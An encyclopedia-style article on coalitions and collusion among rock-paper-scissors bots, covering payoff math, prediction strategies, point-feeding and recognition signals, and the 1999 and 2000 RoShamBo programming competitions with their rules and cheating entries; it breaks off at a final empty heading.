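# Coalitions and Ganging Up among Adaptive Bots: Rock-Paper-Scissors Tournaments and Comparable Contests

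## Rock-paper-scissors as a contest between adaptive programs

Rock-paper-scissors, which programmers often call RoShamBo, is a two-player game in which both players choose their moves at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, paper beats rock, and identical moves draw. Since 1999 programmers have held tournaments in which programs, or bots, play the game against each other. A match between two bots usually lasts 1,000 rounds, each a single simultaneous choice of moves. Most serious entries are adaptive bots, which change their play in response to earlier moves.

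Each entry normally plays for its own score, but some programmers have entered groups of bots that recognise one another and play differently against outsiders, so that several entries raise one competitor's score or lower another's. The same thing has happened in tournaments for other games, and researchers have trained agents that learned related behaviour. In every known rock-paper-scissors case, a programmer wrote the behaviour into the bots; they did not learn it unprompted.

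### Payoffs and random play

A win is worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The table gives the score of the player who picks the row.

| | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A player's score for a match is rounds won minus rounds lost, so it lies between −1,000 and +1,000, and the two players' scores sum to zero.

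Uniform random play means choosing rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each, independently every round. Whatever move the opponent makes, exactly one of the three replies wins, one draws and one loses, so the expected score is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(+1)+\tfrac{1}{3}(0)+\tfrac{1}{3}(-1)=0.$$

A random player's expected score doesn't depend on the opponent's move, so strong and weak opponents both break even on average, in each round and over the match. Luck still affects the result, with a standard deviation of about 26 points over 1,000 rounds.

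The guarantee holds only if the random numbers are unpredictable and a draw is worth exactly zero. In 1999, Tim Dierks reverse-engineered the tournament program's random-number generator and won every round against the random player. In *RPS Battle of Wits*, Bau (2007) describes an online arena where he penalized ties to put random play at a disadvantage.

Darse Billings, who organised the first computer tournament, refused to accept the random player as an entry and told programmers that they shouldn't want to enter it anyway. *RoShamBo Programming Competition* (Billings, 1999) explains that it will finish in the middle of the pack because it cannot exploit the weaker programs. Random play guarantees an expected score of zero against any opponent. This protects it against strong programs, but it also gains nothing on average from a bot that plays rock a thousand times in a row, from which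 any program that detects the pattern could take nearly 1,000 points.

*Rock paper scissors algorithms* (Lu, 2011) gives a small example with ten opponents, nine that play randomly and one that always plays rock. A random player wins half its matches. A bot that always plays paper also wins half its matches against the nine random players, but it always beats the tenth, so it wins 55% overall. It therefore finishes ahead of the random player in this field, even though always playing paper is a terrible strategy in general and no strategy can beat random play on average.

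Tournament fields contain many weak entries, partly because organisers add them. Billings (2000) describes a standard set of exploitable "dummy bots" that played alongside the submissions. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) collected 43 bots from the early competitions and measured each bot's average score per 1,000-round match against a bot drawn from that population. Uniform random play scored 0.00. Iocaine Powder, the winner of the 1999 competition, scored 255.00, and Greenberg, the winner in 2000, scored 288.15.

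Billings distinguished "optimal" play, which cannot lose on average, from "maximal" play, which exploits an opponent's weaknesses. Maximal play has to depart from uniform randomness, so a cleverer opponent can exploit it in turn.

### How a bot predicts

Suppose that the opponent's first ten moves, with R for rock, P for paper and S for scissors, were

P S R R P S S P S R

The crudest way to predict an opponent's next move is to count its past moves. If it has played scissors four times and rock and paper three times each, a frequency counter predicts scissors and plays rock. Billings published a bot of this kind, freqbot2, as sample code for entrants. It does well against opponents that favour one move, but it ignores the order of moves. Against an opponent that cycles through rock, paper, scissors from the first round, freqbot2's counts and tie-breaking rule lead it to make the same move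 as its opponent every time, so all 1,000 rounds are draws even though the pattern is easy to predict. Some counters give recent moves more weight, which helps when an opponent's habits drift, but they still ignore order.

History matching uses the order of moves. The bot takes the most recent run of moves, looks for an earlier occurrence of the same run, and predicts that the opponent will continue as it did then. In the ten moves above, the last three are P S R. The same three opened the match and were followed by rock, so the history matcher predicts rock and plays paper. Some programmers match the bot's own moves instead, or pairs of moves from both players, because an adaptive opponent reacts to the bot's moves. *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* (Bédard-Couture and Kharma, 2019) divides the 1999 entries into those that match history directly and those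 that use statistical methods, such as frequency counters and Markov models, to estimate how likely each move is after a given recent sequence.

Prediction works because most bots' moves follow patterns, even when their programmers tried to avoid them. Lanctot and colleagues trained a separate neural network to predict each bot's next move from the last 20 rounds, and its accuracy on the competition entrants ranged from 48% to 94%. No predictor can do better than 33% in the long run against truly random play.

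However, a bot that predicts well by a fixed rule is itself predictable. In the newsgroup thread that Billings opened for the 1999 contest, the entrant Lee Daniel Crocker described a bot that played an obvious pattern for several rounds, waited for the opponent to start countering it, and then switched to whatever beat the counter. Another entrant, Jason Hutchens, doubted that the points gained after the switch would make up for those lost while setting it up. He may well have been right about good predictors, but the trick can work against any bot that always acts on its own forecast.

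Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder handles this systematically. Its name comes from a battle of wits in the film *The Princess Bride*, and programmers call its method "Sicilian reasoning" after the same scene. The bot derives six candidate strategies from one predictor. Three start from the predictor's forecast of the opponent's move. The other three start from its forecast of the bot's own move, based on the bot's past moves, as if the opponent were using the predictor. Suppose the history matcher predicts rock from the opponent, as above, and paper from the bot. In Lu's notation, the six candidates are as follows.

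| Candidate | What it assumes about the opponent | Bot's move |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Plays rock, as forecast | Paper |
| P1 | Foresees that paper and plays scissors | Rock |
| P2 | Foresees that rock and plays paper | Scissors |
| P′0 | Forecasts paper from the bot and plays scissors | Rock |
| P′1 | Foresees that rock and plays paper | Scissors |
| P′2 | Foresees that scissors and plays rock | Paper |

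One more step of second-guessing in either half of the table leads back to the move at the top of that half. Because the game has only three moves, the second-guessing repeats after three steps rather than producing an infinite regress.

Each move appears exactly twice in the right-hand column, whatever the forecasts are, so the six candidates together give no reason to prefer any move. The bot chooses among them by keeping a score for each. After each round it works out what every candidate would have played, adds a point to those that would have won and takes a point from those that would have lost. It then follows the candidate with the highest score. Iocaine Powder does this across several predictors at once. According to Lanctot and colleagues, these include random guessing, frequency analysis and history matching over six different lengths of history.

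With a plain running total, the program is slow to switch candidates. If a candidate with 200 points starts losing every round while a rival with zero starts winning every round, the program keeps using the first candidate for 100 more rounds. Lu describes a common remedy, which is to multiply all the scores by a number such as 0.9 after each round so that older results count for less. With 0.9, no score can rise above 10, and in the same situation the program switches to the rival after four rounds. A harsher version resets a candidate's score to zero as soon as it loses. This reacts even faster, but an opponent can disrupt it by making an occasional random move.

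Most strong bots also include uniform random play among their candidate strategies. Its score stays near zero, so it ranks first when all the other candidates have negative scores. Switching to random play lets a bot stop losing points, on average, once it detects that the opponent is predicting its moves, but doesn't recover the points it has already lost.

### Turning matches into a ranking

The usual tournament is a round-robin, in which every entry plays every other entry. Organizers can choose a winner from the match scores in more than one way.

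Scoring by margin adds up the match scores, so beating a weak bot by 900 is worth much more than beating it by 60. Scoring by matches won ignores the size of a victory. Bédard-Couture and Kharma report that the 1999 competition published both kinds of ranking and counted a match score between −50 and +50 as a tie. Fifty points is about two standard deviations of a random player's match score, so a random player would tie roughly 19 matches in 20.

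In his announcement for 1999, Billings described an "evolutionary" division that would repeatedly eliminate the lowest finishers until only the strongest programs remained. He expected the margin-scored round-robin to reward the program that exploited weak ones most efficiently, and elimination to reward a program that beat all the others, even narrowly.

Suppose two bots face the same fifteen opponents, ten weak and five strong. Bot A beats each weak opponent by 600 points and loses to each strong one by 60. Bot B beats all fifteen by 60. A leads on total margin, 5,700 points to 900, but B leads on matches won, fifteen to ten. If the organiser removes the ten weak entries, A's total margin falls to −300 and B's to +300.

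RPSContest, a website that has run a continuous competition since 2011, uses a looser form of match counting. An automated system arranges matches as computing time allows and ranks each program by the share of matches it wins, giving recent matches more weight. According to RPSContest's *Frequently Asked Questions*, random programs win about half of their matches and sit near the middle of the leaderboard, while the top entries win 80% to 90%. A match stops as soon as one player's lead exceeds the number of rounds left, so programs get no extra credit for winning by a large margin.

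### Collusion and what resembles it

Collusion is coordination between nominally independent competitors at the expense of the others. One form is feeding points, in which a helper loses on purpose so that its partner, the beneficiary, climbs the table. Players who work towards a joint result in this way form a coalition. To prevent this, Billings's rules for 1999 let one person enter several programs only if they were independent, meaning that none would throw a match to improve another's standing. When in doubt about two programs, he would keep only the latest entry or record the match between them as a zero.

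In June 2000, a reader of the technology news site Slashdot suggested that a programmer could submit many "different" entries and then easily beat them. Because the programmer would already know their tactics, the extra entries would not need to do anything special when they met their partner.

Feeding points selectively is harder, because the helper has to know which opponent it is playing. Billings kept opponents anonymous and let no program carry memory from one match to the next, so bots could recognize each other only by their moves. A recognition signal, which programmers call a handshake, is a sequence of moves or another mark that identifies a partner. For example, two bots might both be written to open with rock, rock, scissors, paper, rock. If a bot sees that opening from its opponent, it switches to the agreed arrangement; otherwise it plays normally. A random player would open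 with those five moves by accident in one match out of 243, on average.

A coalition's target is the player whose score or rank the coalition lowers. Suppose Ann's bot would finish first with 5,000 points and Ben's second with 4,500. Ben then enters a helper that loses all 1,000 rounds to his main bot but plays Ann's bot as an honest entry would. Ben's main bot now finishes first with 5,500 points, and Ann's finishes second. Ann is the target, even though every bot played against hers as it would have without the coalition.

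A results table can also make it look as if many bots have ganged up on one player when they haven't. In the population that Lanctot and colleagues assembled, a player that always chose rock lost by an average of 610.20 points per match. Different programmers had written most of the competition entries independently, and nobody needed to tell their bots to play paper, since a bot that counts its opponent's moves will choose paper after one round. This is uncoordinated exploitation, in which many bots separately take points from the same weak player. Each would play the same moves against always-rock if the two were the only entries in the tournament, whereas Ben's helper loses to Ben's bot only to raise that bot's place in the table.

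Copies of a program fall somewhere in between. Bédard-Couture and Kharma point out that someone who uploads a better-than-average bot a hundred times to a site that ranks by win ratio pushes everyone else down. The copies need no signal and none is designed to lose, but one person has shifted the ranking by controlling many entries. RPSContest encourages people to copy and modify each other's programs, but submitting functional duplicates is grounds for disqualification.

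## What a group of bots can do to one opponent

A rock-paper-scissors match has only two players, so each coalition member faces the target alone. Anything a member does to the target in that match, it could also do without a coalition. The coalition gets its extra power through the tournament standings, by raising a partner's total or withholding points that a rival would normally collect. The tournaments below are constructed examples with round numbers.

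### Feeding points to a partner

Suppose that 50 bots play a round-robin of 1,000-round matches, scored by margin. The best honest entry beats its opponents by 200 points on average, which gives it 9,800 over 49 matches. A mediocre bot averages +20, but its programmer has also entered ten helpers that lose every round to it. Its total is

$$39 \times 20 + 10 \times 1{,}000 = 10{,}780,$$

so it finishes first. Nine helpers would have produced 9,800 points and a tie.

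Losing every round on purpose takes some planning, because both players move at the same time. If the beneficiary played randomly, the helper would break even on average whatever it did. The simplest arrangement is for the helper to play rock every round while the beneficiary plays paper. Even a bot that only counts its opponent's past moves will learn to play paper against this helper, so the beneficiary may need no special code.

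Every point that the beneficiary gains from feeding is one that a helper loses. If the helpers are as good as the beneficiary and break even against each other, feeding lowers each helper's final score from about 780 points to −220.

Helpers add less when the tournament is scored by matches won, because a match that a helper throws is worth one win however lopsided it is. Suppose the honest leader wins 85% of its matches, or about 41.7, and the mediocre bot wins 55%, or about 27.0. Ten helpers raise the mediocre bot only to 31.5 wins, since it would have won five or six of those matches anyway. It would need 33 helpers, two-thirds of the other entries, to pass the leader.

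Murdoch and Zieliński, in *Covert Channels for Collusion in Online Computer Games*, did a similar calculation for leagues that award points for wins and draws. They assume that the outsiders play perfectly, so every match is a draw unless a helper deliberately loses to a beneficiary. If a win earns $p_w$ points and a draw $p_d$, then with $c$ helpers each beneficiary finishes $c(p_w - p_d)$ points ahead of every outsider, so one helper is enough. If the field also contains $r$ weak outsiders that lose to the perfect players and draw with everyone else, each perfect player gains $r(p_w - p_d)$ points too, and the coalition needs more than $r$ helpers.

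The 50-bot example takes as many as ten helpers because exploitable bots give the honest leader points without any agreement, and rock-paper-scissors fields are usually full of them. If all the outsiders played randomly, one helper would normally be enough, because the standard deviation of a random player's total over 49 matches is only about 180 points, and a helper adds 1,000.

Russell and Walsh (2009), in *Manipulating Tournaments in Cup and Round Robin Competitions*, studied how hard it is for a coalition to work out which games to throw. In their model, coalition members can play worse than usual but never better. Throwing a game against an outside target would only help the target, so the coalition has to throw games that help another team finish above it. A computer can quickly check whether this is possible in a round-robin.

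Making one particular team win is also easy to plan if each game shares out a fixed number of points, as margin scoring does once the organiser adds 1,000 to both scores. For other scoring rules, Russell and Walsh show that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They also assume that the coalition knows how every honest game would end. This is a strong assumption in sport, but a weaker one for bots with public source code, because an entrant can run the matches at home.

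In a knockout, a coalition can target one opponent more directly by influencing whom that opponent meets. In an example from Murdoch and Zieliński, Alice and Bob are partners who both beat Carol and lose to Dave, while Carol beats Dave. Alice plays Carol, the winner plays Dave, and the winner of that match plays Bob. If everyone plays honestly, Alice beats Carol, and Dave then beats Alice and Bob to win the tournament. If Alice loses to Carol on purpose, Carol eliminates Dave and Bob beats Carol in the final. *Adaptive Manipulation for Coalitions in Knockout Tournaments* (2024) mentions Olympic badminton as a recent case of human players throwing matches.

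### Denying points to a rival

In rock-paper-scissors, even a very weak bot can hold the strongest program to an average score of zero by switching to uniform random play. Russell and Walsh's assumption that nobody can play better than usual therefore fails in this game, though it is reasonable for sports teams.

Suppose the honest leader would beat each of the ten helpers by 200 points. If the helpers play randomly against it, its expected total falls from 9,800 to 7,800. They can do this without recognising the leader, by playing randomly against everyone except the beneficiary. This takes the most points from the programs that would have exploited them most. The helpers give up whatever they would have won from weak outsiders, but they aren't trying to finish high.

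The table compares feeding and denying in the 50-bot example. It gives the value of each per helper and the number of helpers the mediocre bot needs to finish ahead of the leader.

| Scoring | Gain from a fed match over an ordinary one | Leader's loss from a denied match | Helpers needed, feeding only | Helpers needed, feeding and denying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 980 points | 200 points | 10 | 8 |
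| Matches won | 0.45 wins | 0.35 wins | 33 | 19 |

Under margin scoring, feeding is worth almost five times as much as denying. When only wins count, the two are close in value, because denying cuts a leader's chance of beating a helper from 85% to about 50%.

Denying can also decide a close race by itself. Suppose the beneficiary is a strong bot that averages +190 without help and totals 9,310, just behind the leader's 9,800. Three helpers that play normally against the beneficiary and randomly against the leader cut the leader's total to 9,200. No helper has thrown a match, so the table contains no suspicious 1,000-point defeats.

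To push a rival's score below zero, a helper has to predict the rival's moves better than the rival predicts the helper's. That may be possible against an adaptive bot, particularly if the coalition has its source code, but it is impossible against a rival that plays uniformly at random, unless draws are penalised. A random rival's next move doesn't depend on the match history or on any secret the helpers share, so its expected score stays at zero however many helpers it faces.

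A coalition that knows a target's fixed mix can profit from it unless the target plays rock, paper and scissors with a probability of exactly one third each. MathWorld's *Rock Paper Scissors* gives this mix as the game's only equilibrium.

The guarantee covers the random player's score but not its rank. A bot that would have finished on −300 needs only one helper to reach about +700 and overtake the random player. But the ten helpers in the earlier example drop from 780 points to −220 by promoting their beneficiary, so the random player passes them. A random target can therefore finish higher because of a coalition, though it has no realistic chance of winning with or without one.

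### Two partners against a third player

If three bots play in the same round, as in the Lemonade Stand Game, two of them can act together against the third. In the three-player version of rock-paper-scissors used here, each loser pays 1 and the winners share the money. If all three players choose the same move, or all choose different ones, nobody pays.

Suppose that two partners always play different moves, so that one partner's move beats the other's. The table gives the target's score.

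| Target's move | Partners play paper and rock | Partners play scissors and paper | Partners play rock and scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | −1 | 0 | +½ |
| **Paper** | +½ | −1 | 0 |
| **Scissors** | 0 | +½ | −1 |

The target loses 1 if it copies the partner with the losing move. If it copies the other partner, the two of them split that loser's payment, and if it plays the remaining move, nobody pays. When the partners secretly pick one of the three pairs at random each round, every move gives the target an expected score of

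$$\frac{-1+\tfrac{1}{2}+0}{3}=-\frac{1}{6}.$$

No choice of moves can save the target from this, so it cannot guarantee itself more than −1/6.

The target can guarantee itself an average of −1/6 by playing uniformly at random. Each column of the table also averages −1/6, so a random target gets this average whichever two different moves the partners choose. If the partners both play the same move, the target wins 2, draws, or loses 1, for a higher average of +1/3. Since the partners can hold the target to −1/6, that is the exact value of the game to the target.

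Over 1,000 rounds, the target loses about 167 points, and luck changes a random target's result by only about 20. Random play guarantees an average score of zero in the two-player game, but here it loses steadily to partners that do no more than avoid each other's moves.

The partners need hidden randomness because a target that can predict their two moves will copy the better one and collect +½ every round. Randomizing in public doesn't help, and *Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) gives a general argument for this. If the opponent can see how a die lands, the partners might as well pick the outcome that suits them best and always play as if the die had landed that way.

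The partners must also share their randomness to gain the full 1/6. Let $q$ be the probability that they choose the same move. Against a random target, the averages above give the target an expected score of $-\tfrac{1}{6}+\tfrac{1}{2}q$, which equals −1/6 only if the partners never choose the same move. If they choose independently, they can ensure this only if there is no move that both sometimes play. With only three moves, one partner must then play the same move every time. The target can play whatever beats that move and never lose, because the other partner either matches the target and shares the win, or plays the remaining move and the round is a tie.

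Independent partners can still do a good part of the damage. Let one play rock with probability 2/3 and scissors with probability 1/3, while the other plays paper with probability 2/3 and scissors with probability 1/3. If the target plays rock, its expected score is

$$\tfrac{4}{9}(-1)+\tfrac{2}{9}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)+\tfrac{2}{9}(0)+\tfrac{1}{9}(2)=-\tfrac{1}{9}.$$

Paper and scissors give the same result, so these partners take two-thirds of what a shared secret would give them.

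The value of a shared secret varies a lot between games. *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (Buck, Babyak and colleagues, 2024) calls a coalition synchronous if its members can coordinate each choice, and asynchronous if they can only agree on probabilities beforehand. It analyses two three-player versions of rock-paper-scissors that ignore which move beats which. In "odd man in", if two players make the same move and the third makes a different one, the third collects 1 from each of them. Synchronous partners play different moves and hold the target to an average of −2/3 a round.

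In "odd man out", the odd player pays instead, so the partners want to play the same move without the target guessing it. A random target matches them a third of the time and otherwise pays 2, so its average payoff is −4/3. Dichter and Jiang, in *Asynchronous Coalition in Multi-Player Games, with Applications to Guts Poker*, found numerically that asynchronous partners cannot guarantee themselves any gain in this version. Without a shared secret, matching each other's moves is much harder than avoiding them. If the partners agree on a single move, the target can play it too, and if they randomise separately, they often fail to match.

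*Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) gives a general limit on this advantage. In a game with $n$ players including the opponent, $m$ moves for each player, and payoffs between 0 and 1, shared randomness can multiply the payoff that the team can guarantee by at most $m^{n-2}$. For two partners with two moves each, the limit is 2. Brice and colleagues analyse a coin game that reaches this limit. The partners win only if both match the opponent's choice of heads or tails. They can guarantee a win with probability 1/4 if they randomise independently and 1/2 if they share a source of randomness.

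Brice and colleagues show that a team of three can guarantee at most about 0.278 if each pair of partners shares a source but no source is common to all three. The best guarantee is 1/8 if the three are independent and 1/2 if they all share one source.

Bots can share a secret without communicating during the match. The programmer gives both partners the same starting number, or seed, for a random-number generator, so both compute the same sequence of pairs. *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (2021) studies such teams, which can plan together beforehand but cannot communicate during play, and gives collusion in poker as an example. The arrangement fails if someone else recovers the seed, because they can then compute every pair in advance, much as Tim Dierks predicted the random player's moves in 1999. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy*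 (2017) covers repeated games in which a player's random source leaks to the opponent, as well as games in which a team has no explicit shared source.

### The cost of recognising a partner

An outsider playing uniformly at random matches a recognition signal of $m$ moves with probability $3^{-m}$. Lengthening the signal from five moves to eight cuts the risk of a false match from 1 in 243 to 1 in 6,561.

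In the 50-bot example, helpers play 390 matches against outsiders. With a five-move signal and random outsiders, the helpers would mistake an outsider for their partner 1.6 times on average, and each mistake could give the outsider nearly 1,000 points. An eight-move signal lowers the average to 0.06. If the partners draw while they signal, the three extra moves reduce the beneficiary's total by only 30 points over its ten matches against helpers, so the longer signal is clearly better here.

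The partners can avoid those draws by using different openings. If the helper opens with rock, rock, scissors, paper, rock, the beneficiary can identify itself with paper, paper, rock, scissors, paper, which wins all five rounds. Outsiders that know a bot's fixed opening can still exploit it, but the bot loses at most one point per round compared with average play.

A signal takes up a larger share of a shorter match. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, tested signals in 200-round matches of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. They entered teams of two to five bots against 18 standard strategies and varied the signal from 1 to 16 moves. The best length was about seven, regardless of the size of the team or the field. Shorter signals quickly increased the number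 of outsiders mistaken for teammates, while longer ones used up rounds that the team could have spent helping its leader. A rock-paper-scissors move has three possibilities rather than two, so five moves can form 243 different signals, nearly twice the 128 available with seven moves in the prisoner's dilemma.

Some tournaments add noise by occasionally changing a player's move, which makes long signals risky. If each move is changed with probability 1/10, both partners complete their $m$-move signals correctly with probability $0.9^{2m}$, or 53% for three moves and 23% for seven. Rogers and colleagues used an error-correcting code, which adds redundant moves so that partners can recognise a signal despite a few mistakes. Their best code took 15 moves and raised the probability of mutual recognition to 89%.

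The $3^{-m}$ formula is also optimistic because real opponents rarely open at random. Five rocks, for example, would be a terrible signal in a field that contains a bot that always plays rock. If all ten helpers open identically, a deterministic outsider replies to each in the same way, so it matches the signal against all of them or none. Rogers and colleagues therefore tested their candidate signals against known strategies before choosing. Murdoch and Zieliński generated theirs from a secret number so that the pattern would change from move to move, and put the risk of a false match at no more than about 1 in 960 after ten moves of Connect-4.

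An impostor matches the signal deliberately. In the 50-bot example, an outsider programmed with the signal could collect almost 10,000 points from the ten helpers, more than the honest leader earns from the whole field. The signal would have to come from source code or published match records, since bots carry no memory between matches.

Rogers and colleagues used different signals for the leader and the ordinary team members, so an opponent that met only ordinary members would not see the signal it needed to claim the leader's privileges. Ordinary members also kept checking that an apparent fellow member was still cooperating, and defected if it stopped.

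In rock-paper-scissors, the helper could check its partner more strictly by testing every move. The beneficiary would play a secret sequence for the whole match, while the helper computed the same sequence and always played the move that loses to it. The helper would stop losing on purpose as soon as its opponent departed from the sequence. An outsider that had matched the opening by luck would have only a one-in-three chance of getting each further move right. An impostor that had copied the partner's code could still pass, because the code includes the seed that generates the sequence.

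## The RoShamBo programming competitions of 1999 and 2000

Darse Billings set out rules against helpers before he ran the first of his two rock-paper-scissors competitions. Accounts of the contests describe several kinds of cheating but no coalition, so no organised group ever tested the rules. The rules' likely effect on the groups in the earlier examples is still easy to calculate.

### The contests and their winners

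The International Computer Games Association's page *Roshambo* dates the first competition to September 1999 and the second to July 2000. Entrants were still discussing last-minute submissions on 1 October 1999, so Billings may have run the first one slightly later. The page lists these placings but no scores.

| Place | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Iocaine Powder (Dan Egnor) | Greenberg (Andrzej Nagorko) |
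| 2 | Phasenbot (Jakob Mandelson) | Meminator (Doug Meserve) |
| 3 | MegaHAL (Jason Hutchens) | Iocaine Powder (Dan Egnor) |
| 4 | RussRocker4 (Russ Williams) | MemBot (Doug Meserve) |
| 5 | Biopic (Jonathan Schaeffer) | General Predictor (Don Beal) |

Several of these programs share a design. According to a Slashdot reader who had looked at the 1999 results, Phasenbot was developed from an early version of Iocaine Powder and finished as far ahead of third place as it was behind first. In a note published by ICGA (2000), Egnor let anyone use his source code if they credited him. Nagorko's Greenberg extended Iocaine Powder with better history matching. Programs derived from the same code may play alike, but they aren't partners if each is still trying to beat the other.

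Meserve took two of the first four places in 2000, which shows why Billings needed a rule for people with several entries, though it isn't evidence of collusion. When Lanctot and colleagues replayed 43 of the old bots against each other, Greenberg averaged 33 more points per match than Iocaine Powder, or about 1,400 over 43 matches. If two opponents that normally lost to Iocaine Powder by its average of 255 points had instead lost every round, Iocaine Powder would have gained 1,490 points and overtaken Greenberg.

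### Rules against helpers

Each entry was a function written in C. Billings pasted all the entries into one tournament program, which called each function once per round. Each function had access to every earlier move in the current match and to the match's length, which was 1,000 rounds. It could use about a second of computing time per match.

Hutchens asked whether a program could use what it had learned about an opponent in a previous meeting. Billings ruled this out, although he might run several tournaments to reduce the effect of luck.

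The memory rule depended on programmers obeying it, or on Billings reading their code. His sample bot, freqbot2, counted its opponent's moves in static variables, which in C keep their values between function calls, and reset the counts to zero at the start of each match. A program without that reset would have carried its counts into the next match. Because all the entries ran inside one program, two functions by the same author could also have left messages for each other in shared memory. Billings could have found either trick in the source code, which entrants had to submit.

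Billings required that one person's entries be independent of each other. This rule applied to people such as Sunir Shah, who mentioned in the newsgroup thread that he had written two bots. The penalty for breaking it was either to keep only the last entry or to score the match between the entries as a zero.

Either penalty would have stopped the feeding in the 50-bot example. If Billings had scored the ten thrown matches as zeros, the mediocre bot would have fallen from 10,780 points to 780, about 9,000 behind the honest leader.

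The rule was less effective against helpers that only denied points to a rival, like the three that helped their partner win narrowly, by 9,310 points to 9,200. These helpers lost no matches on purpose, so Billings would have had little reason to intervene.

If he had scored the partners' matches as zeros anyway, the beneficiary would have lost its ordinary winnings against the three helpers and dropped to 8,740. Adding more helpers would hardly have changed this, since each would have lowered the leader's score by 200 points and the beneficiary's by 190. Scoring every match between entries by the same author as zero, suspicious or not, would therefore have been a much stronger rule against denial. It would also have penalised honest people who entered two bots, though only by the points that one bot would have won from the other.

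No version of the rule covers friends who enter under their own names and collude. Billings would have had to notice the collusion in their code or in the match scores.

### Why elimination makes feeding less useful

Billings's "evolutionary" division was to eliminate the lowest finishers in stages. Points from a helper would count only while the helper was still in the tournament, and throwing a match would probably get the helper eliminated sooner.

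Suppose twelve programs remain: an honest leader, a beneficiary and ten helpers. The leader beats each of the others by 200 points. Each helper loses to the beneficiary by 1,000 points and breaks even against the other helpers. The organiser removes the lowest finisher after each round-robin.

| Helpers left | Leader's total | Beneficiary's total | Each helper's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,200 | 9,800 | −1,200 |
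| 5 | 1,200 | 4,800 | −1,200 |
| 1 | 400 | 800 | −1,200 |
| 0 | 200 | −200 | – |

The beneficiary leads every table until the last helper leaves. It then loses the final and takes the second place that feeding had guaranteed, because feeding cannot give it first.

In a full tournament, a bot that always plays rock would probably be eliminated before the helpers, because it loses heavily to most of the field, while a competent helper has only one disastrous match. But an honest program of the same standard would outlast the helper. Once all the helpers had been eliminated, the beneficiary would have to survive on its own ability against opponents that had got that far without help.

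If the tournament eliminates only one program at a time, a program that beats every remaining opponent, however narrowly, is safe. The totals in a round-robin add up to zero, so the lowest total must be negative unless all the programs are tied. A program with a positive total therefore cannot finish last, however much the others help each other.

This protection disappears if the organiser removes several programs at once. Suppose an honest program beats each of three partners by 10 points and totals +30. One partner loses by 1,000 to each of the other two, which draw with each other and finish on +990 each. The honest program comes third, so it is eliminated if the organiser removes the bottom two, even though it beat every opponent. Billings's announcement didn't specify how many programs he would remove at a time.

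Elimination also makes random play much more effective than in an ordinary round-robin. When players are eliminated one at a time, a random player's total stays near zero while programs with clearly negative totals drop out. The random player should often get close to the final, where it would have an even chance against any opponent. A coalition could therefore have its beneficiary play randomly against all outsiders. The helpers would protect it from bad luck in the early stages, but it could get a long way without them.

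### The cheating programs

Billings said it was "not in the spirit of the competition" to manipulate the tournament program, predict its random-number generator, or tamper with the arrays that other entries used. He still recognised an unofficial "supermodified" class for programs that did these things.

Tim Dierks won this class with Nostradamus, a program written to predict the random player's moves. Billings congratulated Dierks on his "cheat early and often" attitude but kept Nostradamus out of the official event, and said he might replace the random number generator.

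The same weakness could have affected honest entries that switched to random play when they were losing. If they used the tournament's random number generator, a program that predicted its output might also have predicted their moves. A Slashdot reader raised this possibility before the 2000 contest and recommended that entrants write their own generators. The rules allowed this if the generator started from a fixed seed, so that Billings could reproduce the results.

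Another reader summarised three more cheating programs from Billings's results page, including Fork Bot and The Matrix. In every round, Fork Bot split the running tournament into three copies and played a different move in each, then shut down the copies in which it had lost and continued in the one where it had won. The Matrix won every round of every match because its author had also written the tournament software.

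The third was the Psychic Friends Network, which won 998 of its 1,000 rounds against every opponent except The Matrix. Nothing in the description suggests that it was a group of cooperating bots, despite its name. The reader called its code almost impossible to follow and thought it interfered directly with the stack, the part of memory where a running program keeps its temporary data.

The Psychic Friends Network's match against Fork Bot is also evidence against cooperation. Fork Bot played rock, paper and scissors in three separate copies of the tournament and lost in all three, so it shut down every copy and forfeited. The Psychic Friends Network either found out its opponent's move in each copy or changed the recorded result, which explains the losses without any agreement to throw the match.

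### Weak opponents that everyone exploited

Lanctot and colleagues describe 18 of the dummy bots that Billings added to the field. For six of them, the table gives the best reply and the average score it would earn over 1,000 rounds, calculated from the bots' rules.

| Dummy bot | How it plays | Best reply | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RockBot | Always rock | Always paper | 1,000 |
| RotateBot | Rock, paper, scissors, in that order | Paper, scissors, rock | 1,000 |
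| CopyBot | Whatever beats the opponent's last move | Whatever beats CopyBot's coming move | About 1,000 |
| SwitchBot | Never repeats a move; picks evenly between the other two | The one of those two that beats the other | 500 |
| R226Bot | 20% rock, 20% paper, 60% scissors | Always rock | 400 |
| SwitchALot | Repeats its last move 12% of the time; otherwise like SwitchBot | As for SwitchBot | 320 |

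For example, after SwitchALot plays rock, its next move is rock with probability 0.12, and paper or scissors with probability 0.44 each. Scissors beats paper, draws with scissors and loses to rock, so an opponent who plays scissors earns 0.44 − 0.12 = 0.32 points per round on average.

The best reply to each dummy bot depends only on that bot's own rule, so any number of programs could learn it without an agreement. The strong programs earned a large part of their scores through this uncoordinated exploitation. According to a Slashdot reader, RockBot, which never changed its move, finished 39th out of 42 in 1999, so three programs did worse. Egnor commented in the same discussion that many of the real entries were also quite predictable.

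A bot that loses to everyone is also a poor helper. If it loses 1,000 points to its partner and nearly as many to every other competent program, the partner gains almost nothing on its rivals. A useful helper has to lose far more to its partner than to those rivals, either by recognising the partner or by having a weakness that only the partner knows how to exploit.

However, a bot can lose heavily to one particular opponent without throwing the match. Billings's dummy bots included FlatBot3, which tries to play each move equally often, and AntiFlatBot, which he designed to exploit FlatBot3 as much as possible. FlatBot3 doesn't recognise AntiFlatBot or lose to it on purpose. The match score alone could still suggest collusion, and ruling that out would require looking at the code.

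### Did the dummy bots decide the winner?

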